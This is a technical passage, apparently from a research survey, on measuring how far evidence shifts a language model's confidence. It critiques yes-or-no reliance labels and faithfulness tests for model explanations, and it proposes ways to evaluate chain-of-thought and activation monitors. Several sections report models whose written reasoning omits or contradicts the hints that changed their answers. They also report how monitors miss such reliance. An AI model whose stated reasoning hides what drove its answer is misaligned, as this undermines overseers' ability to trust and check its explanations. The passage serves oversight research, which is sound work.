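Suppose repeated calls differ by 9 points on average. If the noise follows a bell curve, the standard deviation of the difference between two calls is √(π/2) times the average difference, or 11.3 points. An observed shift is also a difference between two calls, so noise adds the same 11.3 points to every shift. The standard error of an average over n pairs is 11.3/√n, and getting it down to 1 point takes 11.3², or about 127 pairs. In general, if d is the average difference between repeated calls and s is the standard error the researcher wants, noise alone requires

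n = (π/2) × (d/s)²

For GPT-6.1 Sol, where d is 2.3, that is only about 8 pairs.

The real number is higher because pairs also differ from one another. In Jhang's data, the standard deviation of movement between items was 15.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.9 for Qwen3-8B and 23.7 for OLMo-2. A standard error of 1 point would therefore take 234, 286 and 562 items respectively. For GPT-6.1 Sol, almost none of the variation between items is noise. Graded labels can reduce these numbers when the researcher wants the mean signed error. Some items move the model further because they warrant more movement, and subtracting the label removes that part of the variation.

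To estimate the average shift more precisely, a researcher should write more pairs rather than repeat calls, unless pairs are hard to write. Suppose the real shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, and calling the model once per version adds noise with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. She then needs 227 pairs and 454 calls. With four calls per version, she needs 132 pairs but 1,056 calls for the same precision.

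Repeated calls are worthwhile when a score depends on individual pairs, as tolerance does. If noise gives each observed shift a standard deviation of 3 decibans, a model whose underlying shifts all match the labels will have observed shifts within 2 decibans of the label on only about half of the pairs. Averaging four calls per version raises this to about 82%.

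## What a yes-or-no reliance label leaves out

To measure a shift in confidence, researchers must choose how to read the model's confidence and often have to call the model repeatedly. Many studies of whether a model used a piece of evidence take a simpler approach. Researchers run the model with and without the evidence and record only whether the answer changed, which gives a yes-or-no reliance label. They use these labels to judge both models' explanations of their answers and the monitors that try to detect reliance.

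### How researchers make the label

The evidence is often a hint, such as a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. The researcher asks the question first without the hint and then with it, and marks the model as reliant if its answer changes to the hinted one.

The choice of questions affects the result. *CRoS* (2026) gives hints toward wrong answers, and only on questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so a switch is unlikely to come from the model's own errors. The paper then counts how often the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence when the model switches. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints about half as often when the test included only questions it could answer. Bayes' rule would predict this, because a hint is less likely to change an answer the model is already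 confident in.

*Lie to Me* (2026) points out that errors in the answer key can slightly inflate the measured influence of hints, because a model may use sound reasoning to switch to a hinted answer that is marked wrong but is actually right.

Chance can produce false labels too. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) samples each answer randomly from the model's probabilities, so, as it acknowledges, its labels show only that two answers differed, not that the hint caused the difference. Suppose a model answers yes in 70% of samples, with or without a hint of "yes". In 21% of pairs (0.3 × 0.7), it will answer no without the hint and yes with it, and be labeled as relying on a hint that had no effect. Subtracting the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer without the hint corrects the average but not the individual labels.

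### Large shifts that leave the answer alone

Even without chance errors, the label doesn't record the size of the shift in probability. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, which counts as influential because it changes the top answer. An edit that raises the probability from 1% to 49% doesn't count, because the top answer stays the same. In log-odds, the first shift is 0.3 decibans and the second is 19.8.

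By the same reasoning as the no-flip condition, the 90% bridge bulletin changes a well-calibrated model's answer only if the model starts between 0.10 and 0.50, and the 60% bulletin only if it starts between 0.40 and 0.50. A model that rises from 0.60 to 0.93 after reading the 90% bulletin gets the label "no reliance" because its answer stays the same.

Over many questions, the share of changed answers gives some information about the strength of the evidence. If starting probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 90% bulletin would change 40% of answers and the 60% bulletin 10%. But researchers who study conclusion-preserving edits choose questions on which the answer should stay the same. On those questions, a well-calibrated model gets the same label for both bulletins.

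### The Counterfactual Test

Siegel and colleagues studied whether models' explanations are faithful, meaning that they report what influenced the answer. They built on the Counterfactual Test, which Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). That test inserts words into the input and looks for cases where the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words. In one example, a model judges whether "a tall person in a suit" describes a man in a black suit. When the description becomes "a tall person in a blue suit", the model changes its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", but explains that "a man is not a tall person".

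Let Fᵢ be 1 if edit i changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let Mᵢ be 1 if the explanation mentions the edit and 0 if it doesn't. The test's score is the share of answer-changing edits that the explanation mentions:

Counterfactual Test = ΣFᵢMᵢ ÷ ΣFᵢ

Atanasova and colleagues tested small T5 models on three datasets by inserting both random words and words from a trained editor into the inputs. In the worst-scoring setup on each dataset, they found insertions that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the model's explanation for 37% to 59% of test inputs. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, partly because they depend on how well the editor finds such words.

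Siegel and colleagues identified two weaknesses in the test. It does not account for the size of the shift, and a model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because the explanation will then mention every edit, important or not.

### Correlating mention with the size of the shift

Their remedy, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, measures influence by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before the edit (P) and after it (Q):

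Tᵢ = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over the possible answers x

For a yes-or-no question, this is just the change in the probability of yes. The score is the correlation between this distance and mention:

Correlational Counterfactual Test = Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)(Mᵢ − M̄) ÷ √(Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)² × Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)²)

where T̄ and M̄ are averages over all the edits. Suppose a researcher inserts one word into each of five different bulletins about bridges:

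| Inserted word | Probability of "open" | T | Answer changes | Explanation mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repainted | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 | Yes | No |
| inspected | 0.01 to 0.49 | 0.48 | No | Yes |
| reopened | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| long | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.02 | No | No |
| windswept | 0.95 to 0.60 | 0.35 | No | Yes |

The model's explanation includes exactly the three words that shifted its confidence most. The model scores 0.5 on the Counterfactual Test, because the explanation includes only one of the two words that changed its answer, but 0.97 on the correlational test. Repeating the whole input, which would raise the first score, would not raise the second, because a correlation can be computed only if some edits go unmentioned.

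The two tests gave very different results for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, when it explained its answers afterward:

| Task | Answer-changing words not mentioned | Correlational score |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA: commonsense multiple choice | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE: which sentence defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks the most faithful on the first measure and the least faithful on the second. Its explanations often repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned influential and unimportant words at similar rates.

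In one e-SNLI item, the text describes children napping, and the hypothesis is that they are playing childish games. Inserting "gloriously" before "playing" shifted the answer probabilities substantially, by 0.21 in total, but the answer remained "contradiction". The explanation mentioned the word, but the Counterfactual Test would have ignored that mention.

Total variation distance, like any measure in percentage points, understates shifts near certainty. Siegel and colleagues chose it partly because it gives little weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which rarely affect the answer. The change in log-odds would be a better measure for someone who also relies on the model's confidence.

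A correlation also depends on how many of the edits change the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for this in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, for the case where influence and mention are both yes-or-no. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the edits that change the answer and 20% of the rest. The correlation is 0.60 if half of the edits change the answer, but only 0.17 if 1.4% do, which was the share for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE. When influential edits are rare, the correlation favours short explanations because they mention fewer unimportant words. The paper proposes a replacement score that doesn't depend on how rare influential edits are, but it counts only changed answers as influence, so it again leaves out the size of the shift.

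### The same tests on images

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes objects from pictures instead of inserting words. An image editor erases one object, such as a backpack, and the model answers the same question about the original and edited pictures. The benchmark has 2,841 pairs from A-OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures, and 2,466 from SNLI-VE, which tests whether a sentence follows from a picture. Eight open models either answered and then explained, or reasoned step by step before answering.

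The paper defines its yes-or-no score over all N pairs:

binary score = 1 − ΣFᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) ÷ N

A pair can lower this score only if the answer changes, which it seldom does. The averages over the eight models were:

| | A-OKVQA, answer first | A-OKVQA, reasoning first | SNLI-VE, answer first | SNLI-VE, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary score | 0.951 | 0.930 | 0.949 | 0.895 |
| Correlational score | 0.303 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.129 |

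A high binary score can hide many failures. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first on A-OKVQA, its binary score was 0.954, but its explanations did not mention the object in 132 of the 313 cases (42%) where removing that object changed the answer.

The correlational score was higher when the model answered before explaining in all 16 comparisons, each of one model on one dataset. The paper concludes that explanations written after the answer are more faithful. Length may account for some of the difference, because the reasoning-first explanations were longer in every comparison and a correlation can penalise long explanations. But length is unlikely to account for all of it, because among pairs where the answer changed, the reasoning-first explanations mentioned the object less often in 14 of the 16 comparisons, despite being longer.

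A control experiment suggests that a changed answer on a single picture is also weak evidence that the model relied on the removed object. When the editor reproduced 500 SNLI-VE pictures without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer on 3.6% of them when it answered first and 8.0% when it reasoned first. With an object removed from the same pictures, the figures were 9.4% and 13.8%. Many of the changed answers may therefore have had nothing to do with the missing object, especially when the model reasoned first. In those cases, an explanation that didn't mention the object would be no less faithful for leaving it out.

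### Monitors for hint reliance

Monitors inherit the limits of the labels that researchers use to train and test them. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, the target Y that each monitor has to predict is

Y = 1 if the answer changes when the hint is added and the new answer matches the hint; otherwise Y = 0

The yes-or-no label Y does not record influence that leaves the answer unchanged. The hint always gives the correct answer, so Y must be 0 whenever the model is already right without it. This affects most of the questions, since the version of the model that writes out its reasoning was right without a hint on 59.5% of the maths questions and 63.2% of the commonsense ones. Y is 0 on all of these questions, whether the hint raised the model's confidence from 0.51 to 0.99 or had no effect.

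The team had a good reason to use correct hints. A model rarely gives a particular wrong answer by itself, so if its answer matched a wrong hint, the hint would nearly always have changed the answer. A monitor could then succeed just by checking whether the answer matched the hint. With correct hints, the monitor has to distinguish a model that followed the hint from one that would have been right anyway.

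The table shows how well four kinds of monitor detected reliance in the model that writes out its reasoning, on datasets the monitors weren't trained on. Each score is the chance that the monitor ranks a reliant case above a non-reliant one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | How it works | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Reports reliance whenever the answer matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.56 |
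| Prompted model | Qwen3-14B reads the reasoning and answer and judges | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned model | A language model learns from labelled outputs | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Activation probe | A classifier reads the hidden states at the answer | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The monitors that read text did well on maths mainly because the model's answer often visibly contradicted its last calculation when it had relied on the hint. This happened in 79% of reliant cases and 4% of the others. In one case, the written calculation came to 80 but the model answered 60. On commonsense questions, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of reliant cases and 7% of the others. When the team replaced the reasoning in the reliant cases with reasoning from random questions, the fine-tuned monitor's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

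The study also tested models that reason in hidden states instead of words. The probe was the best monitor for most tasks and types of model, but its score fell to 0.53 on new commonsense questions for one of the hidden-state models. All the models were versions of the same one-billion-parameter Llama, which the team had trained to follow hints, so reliance may look different when it arises naturally.

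These results show that a monitor can often detect when a hint has changed the answer, but not that it can detect a hint that only raised the model's confidence. Text monitors would lose their main clue, a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. The probe's training labels group such hints with hints that had no effect, so a probe that responded to them would get a worse score. The same problem can affect monitors that use activations to detect whether a model used a retrieved document.

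### When a yes-or-no label is enough

Binary labels have advantages. A researcher needs only two answers per question, and can label models whose developers don't release token probabilities. Anyone can check a label by running the same two prompts and comparing the answers, without choosing a readout or correcting for its noise. The labels are also sufficient when a decision depends only on the answer. If a program files each customer's letter under the category the model outputs, raising that category's probability from 0.70 to 0.90 doesn't change where the letter goes.

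The best evidence for binary labels comes from the follow-up by Siegel and colleagues, which covers 75 models. They replaced total variation distance with a record of whether the answer changed, and correlated that record with whether the explanation mentioned the edit. This binary score accounted for 92% of the variation in the correlational test across datasets, models and prompts. The original Counterfactual Test, which uses the same binary record, accounted for 9%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from checking whether explanations leave out unimportant edits, and little from measuring how far the model's probabilities shift.

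That result may not hold for other kinds of edit, because the team inserted random adjectives and adverbs, most of which had little effect on the model. The scores were also averaged over many edits, so the result doesn't show that a binary label is accurate for any one of them. The simpler score can't be calculated on pairs where the answer never changes, because it correlates mention with whether the answer changed, which doesn't vary across those pairs.

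### When confidence decides what happens

A binary label fails when a system uses the model's confidence to decide whether to act, abstain or ask a person. Suppose a haulage company sends a lorry automatically if the model is at least 95% confident that the bridge is open. Between 70% and 95%, a dispatcher checks first, and below 70% the lorry stays in the depot. The model starts at 0.75:

| Evidence | Warranted confidence | Answer | What the company does |
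|---|---|---|---|
| No bulletin | 0.75 | Yes | A dispatcher checks |
| 60% bulletin | 0.82 | Yes | A dispatcher checks |
| 90% bulletin | 0.96 | Yes | The lorry leaves |

The answer is always yes, so the reliance label is "no" for both bulletins. But after the 90% bulletin, the dispatcher is no longer involved in the decision. If the model ignores the note about accuracy and gives 0.96 after either bulletin, the company will also send lorries based on the 60% bulletin. The bridge will be closed for 18% of those trips, although the model's confidence implies about 4%. This model would get the same reliance labels as one that weighed both bulletins correctly.

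Models also make such choices themselves, since Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence affects whether it declines to answer.

The company could instead record whether the bulletin changed its action. That label would catch the failure here, but it would depend on the thresholds. If the company raised its limit for automatic departures from 95% to 97%, the 90% bulletin would no longer change the action, and the company would have to recheck every label. A researcher who stores the model's confidence with and without the bulletin can work out the label for any threshold later, but she can't recover the two confidences from a yes or a no.

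## Testing internal monitors against graded shifts

If the bridge model answers yes after either bulletin, neither its answer nor a reliance label shows whether the note about accuracy had any effect, but its internal activations might. Several tools use these activations to classify an answer as coming from a retrieved document or from the model's memory. Each tool computes a number and applies a threshold to it. The number could change with small shifts in confidence even when the classification stays the same, so researchers should test the number itself.

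### What three current tools compute

In May, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's hidden states with and without a document in the prompt. At each chosen layer, they take the hidden state at the last token of each run and subtract:

d = h(with document) − h(without document)

They then project d onto the direction in which such differences vary most across a set of examples. This gives one signed number per layer. A simple classifier combines the numbers from 10 to 23 layers, along with some measures of the output, into a single score.

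Their labels record whether the model had probably seen the document in training and so could answer from memory. For each of nine models, they used 250 Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017 ("seen") and half from after February 2018 ("unseen"). The score ranked a seen passage above an unseen one 71% to 95% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% for the best measure based on the text's probability.

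These labels are weak. All nine models date from 2024, so they may well have trained on the later passages too, and the score may partly reflect the age of the text. On MIMIR, another dataset, the score did no better than chance. According to the paper, the score also can't show which source the model used for any single answer.

In October, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) published a second paper with the same main title. They tested a similar score on models with known training data and found no reliable sign that it detects exposure. For five small Pythia models, the score ranked seen texts above unseen ones 50.5% to 51.0% of the time. For OLMo-2, the figure was 50.8%, but that test was too small to rule out a weak signal.

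The October paper's main experiments use a better label, the answer that the model gives after reading an edited passage. The researchers take a question that the model answers from memory, for example with "Paris", and pair a passage that names Paris with a copy edited to name Rome. They subtract the hidden states of the model's runs on the two passages and compute both the signed projection and the size of the difference.

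On 112 questions, the magnitude predicted Llama-3.1-8B's choice much better than the signed projection, with scores of 0.960 and 0.593 (0.5 is chance). But the signed direction was better for changing the model's behaviour. On 110 questions where Llama had kept its memorized answer, pushing its hidden states along this direction changed 24 answers to the passage's answer. A push of equal size that used only the magnitude changed none.

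This experiment also includes a continuous measure, the answer margin, which is the model's log score for the passage's answer minus its log score for the remembered one. The push moved the margin by 0.41 on average, although 86 of the 110 answers stayed the same. If the logarithms are natural and each answer is one token long, the average shift is 1.8 decibans, about the weight of the 60% bulletin. The result needs independent replication because, in a related experiment, the 95% intervals for 12 effects have almost identical widths, even though they come from two models, one tested on 120 questions and the other on 87.

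DarkLens needs only one run, with the document present. Its measure of context use is the share of the hidden state in directions that barely affect the next word, which Kuleshova and colleagues calculate as

Dark Matter Ratio = length of the hidden state's part in these directions ÷ length of the whole hidden state

If a hidden state has length 10 and its component in these directions has length 3, the ratio is 0.3. A higher ratio is meant to indicate more use of the document. DarkLens measures how strongly the model's stored knowledge changes its next-word predictions, subtracts a multiple of the ratio, and averages the result over the response.

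The team tested DarkLens on answers and summaries that annotators had checked for claims the document didn't support. DarkLens ranked responses with unsupported claims above those without them 58% to 77% of the time. The ratio performed close to chance when random directions replaced the chosen ones, so the choice of directions matters. But the annotations don't show whether an answer came from memory, because a model can misread a document it relied on or remember a fact that the document also contains.

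### Signals before and after the document

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested which signals reveal an answer's source. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them. The researchers pick a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, often a date, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. If the model gives the false number, they label the claim contextual. If it repeats the original, they label the claim parametric, meaning it came from memory. They discard cases where the original number also appears in the question or the new answer contains neither number.

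The first version of the test left the passage titles unedited, so a model could still read the true year there. Editing the titles too reduced the parametric share from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The same mistake could spoil a conclusion-preserving edit, for example if a researcher changes a publication date in the text but leaves the original date in the header.

After the correction, the parametric share ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also depended on how far the researchers moved the date:

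| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date that is off by 150 years may be reasoning well, since an implausible report deserves less trust. Abbas and colleagues accept that their label partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence.

Citations didn't distinguish parametric claims from contextual ones. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of parametric claims had a citation, about the same as for contextual claims. A separate model that judges whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two apart. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rated parametric claims as better supported on average, although none of the passages cited for them contained the claimed number after the edit.

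The researchers then looked at the model's output probabilities at the token where the number appears. One of their measures is entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. The table shows how well each signal separated parametric claims from contextual ones:

| Signal | Lowest and highest score over six models |
|---|---|
| Log-probability without the document | 0.673 to 0.811 |
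| Entropy without the document | 0.607 to 0.833 |
| Change in log-probability when the document is added | 0.695 to 0.855 |
| Change in entropy when the document is added | 0.697 to 0.877 |
| Log-probability with the document | 0.191 to 0.576 |
| Entropy with the document | 0.191 to 0.578 |

For five of the six models, the last two signals were indistinguishable from chance. The score of 0.191 means little because it comes from the smallest model, which had only six parametric claims. In Abbas and colleagues' explanation of the pattern, a passage that states a fact hardly changes a model's probabilities if the model has already learned the fact, but makes the model confident if it hasn't. The two cases therefore look alike once the passage is in the prompt.

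The better signals measure what the model knew more than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims, and 13.2% of these were parametric, compared with 2.9% of the other 205. But the model still followed the edited passage for 191 of those 220 claims. Among claims the model already knew, the score for the change in entropy fell from 0.776 to 0.651.

The signals are also too weak to act on. If missing a parametric claim costs c times as much as a false alarm, flagging claims is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds

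1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are correct, and the best result for any model was 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, 25% is enough. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of misses and false alarms by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by at most 7% for the others. These figures apply when the detector is told which number to check. When it had to search the whole answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

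The experiments didn't test hidden states, which may contain information that the output probabilities don't. They therefore don't rule out a tool like DarkLens, which also works with the document present.

### Why a shift needs two readings

A single reading with the document present has the same problem with shifts in confidence. A model that starts at 0.75 and reads the 90% bulletin should end at 0.964, while one that starts at 0.95 and reads the 60% bulletin should end at 0.966. The evidence is worth 9.5 decibans in the first case and 1.8 in the second, but a monitor that measures only the final confidence can't distinguish them. It needs a second reading, or a signal in the hidden states that records how far the model moved.

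For a counterfactual pair, a run without the document isn't the right second reading. It is the same for both versions, so it disappears when the researcher subtracts one version's score from the other's:

(h(strong) − h(none)) − (h(weak) − h(none)) = h(strong) − h(weak)

The same cancellation happens with log-odds, leaving a comparison between two runs that both include the document. When computed from the output probabilities for yes and no, this comparison is the observed shift, measured by token probability. A monitor built on it would match that readout exactly but add no information.

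The comparison might add something with hidden states. With-document signals were found unable to identify an answer's source across different questions, but they may still track a change of evidence within one question. The method probably needs new directions, though, because the one in the May paper describes the difference between having a document and having none, and a change from 90% to 60% may move the hidden states in a different direction.

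### A test for monitors

None of these four papers tests its tool on a conclusion-preserving edit. To run such a test, a researcher needs a model whose activations she can read and a set of questions with several versions of the source. She can then proceed as follows:

1. Run the monitor on every version and record its score before any threshold.
2. Measure the model's confidence on every version, preferably with a readout that the monitor doesn't use.
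3. Within each question, calculate the changes in score and in log-odds between versions, and correlate them.
4. Choose a threshold that only 5% of zero-shift controls exceed, and plot the share of real pairs above it against the size of the observed shift.
5. On separate questions, fit a map from changes in score to decibans, then measure its error on the test questions.

The comparisons have to be within questions because scores also differ between questions. If a monitor always scores familiar topics higher, and those topics happen to have stronger sources, its scores will correlate with the model's shifts across the whole dataset even if it doesn't respond to the evidence.

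Controls are especially important when measuring the size of the hidden-state difference, because even a harmless rewording gives a positive value. The researcher has to show that a real edit gives a larger one. The size also can't show whether confidence rose or fell, though a signed score might.

The fitting questions must be separate from the test questions because a flexible map can overfit the questions it was fitted on. Earlier choices, such as the layer, the number of directions and the weights in DarkLens, must also be made on separate questions. Kuleshova and colleagues select these on validation data. The researcher should fit a new map for each model, since a ratio of 0.3 in one may not mean the same in another.

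### Four pairs and a threshold of 20 points

Suppose a model starts at 0.60 and weighs the bulletins correctly. The stronger version is always the 90% bulletin, which raises its confidence to 0.931. The weaker versions give lower accuracies, and a control only rewords the note. On separate questions, the researcher has found that a change of 0.01 in the monitor's score corresponds to 0.25 decibans. The results for four pairs are:

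| Second version | Confidence | Observed fall | Change in monitor's score | Estimated fall | Verdict at 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.692 | 24 points (7.8 decibans) | 0.30 | 23 points (7.5 decibans) | Influence |
| 74% | 0.810 | 12 points (5.0 decibans) | 0.21 | 13 points (5.3 decibans) | No influence |
| 86% | 0.902 | 3 points (1.7 decibans) | 0.06 | 3 points (1.5 decibans) | No influence |
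| 90%, reworded | 0.931 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 points (0.3 decibans) | No influence |

The monitor's estimates are all within 0.3 decibans of the observed falls, but a 20-point threshold puts two real influences in the same category as the control. One of them is large enough to matter, because the chance that the bridge is closed rises from 7% to 19% when accuracy falls from 90% to 74%.

The threshold also hides the difference between a good monitor and a poor one. Suppose a second monitor's scores change by 0.30, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.01. It detects only the largest shift, but gives the same four verdicts as the first monitor. Its score changes still have a correlation of 0.80 with the observed falls in decibans, because the one large shift dominates the calculation. The first monitor's correlation is above 0.99.

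The plot of detection rates clearly separates the two monitors. Suppose the first monitor's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 decibans. Then 5% of controls will exceed a threshold of 3.3 decibans, and at that threshold the monitor will detect about 99% of the 24-point shifts, 80% of the 12-point shifts and 21% of the 3-point shifts. The second monitor will detect only about 5% of the 12-point shifts and 5% of the 3-point shifts.

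A threshold set in decibans also works when the model starts near certainty. At a starting confidence of 0.95, a 20-point threshold could never detect the change from 90% to 60%.

### Separate verdicts on the monitor and the model

Because the monitor's target is the observed shift and the model's is the warranted one, the researcher should calculate two errors for each pair:

monitor's error = estimated shift − observed shift

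model's error = observed shift − warranted shift

For the change from the 90% bulletin to the 60% bulletin, she might find these falls in decibans:

| Case | Warranted | Observed | Estimated | Monitor's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weighs the note correctly | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Model ignores the note | 7.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −7.8 |
| Model overreacts | 7.8 | 11.9 | 11.5 | −0.4 | 4.1 |
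| Model ignores the note, and the monitor estimates from the text | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | −7.8 |

In the second and third rows, the monitor is right and the model is wrong. In *Cited but Unused*, for example, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the first iPhone came out in 1967 after the researchers changed the date in the passages. The answer is false, but a monitor should report that the model took it from the passages. Kuleshova and colleagues warn that DarkLens will rate a faithfully repeated error as well grounded, and that users may take this rating to mean the claim is true.

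People also confuse the two verdicts. When Abbas and colleagues asked three annotators to judge where 120 answers had come from, the majority disagreed with the automatic label on 20. In 18 of those cases, the model had given the passage's false value but the annotators attributed the answer to memory. The researchers think the annotators took obviously false answers to be the model's own mistakes. Human judgements of reliance may therefore be poor labels for a monitor, especially when the model is wrong.

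The last row of the table shows the failure that is hardest to catch. This monitor calculates the shift in confidence that the note warrants instead of detecting the shift the model made. If the model weighed every note correctly, such a monitor would get a perfect score, so the test needs pairs where the model weighs the note incorrectly. A tool that reads hidden states can fail this way too, because those states may contain the note's figure even if the model doesn't use it.

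In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B identified the more accurate source but didn't act on that information. It would be a good model for this test if its confidence doesn't move either. A correct monitor should then report a shift close to zero, and one that reports 7.8 decibans is detecting the content of the note rather than a change in the model's confidence.
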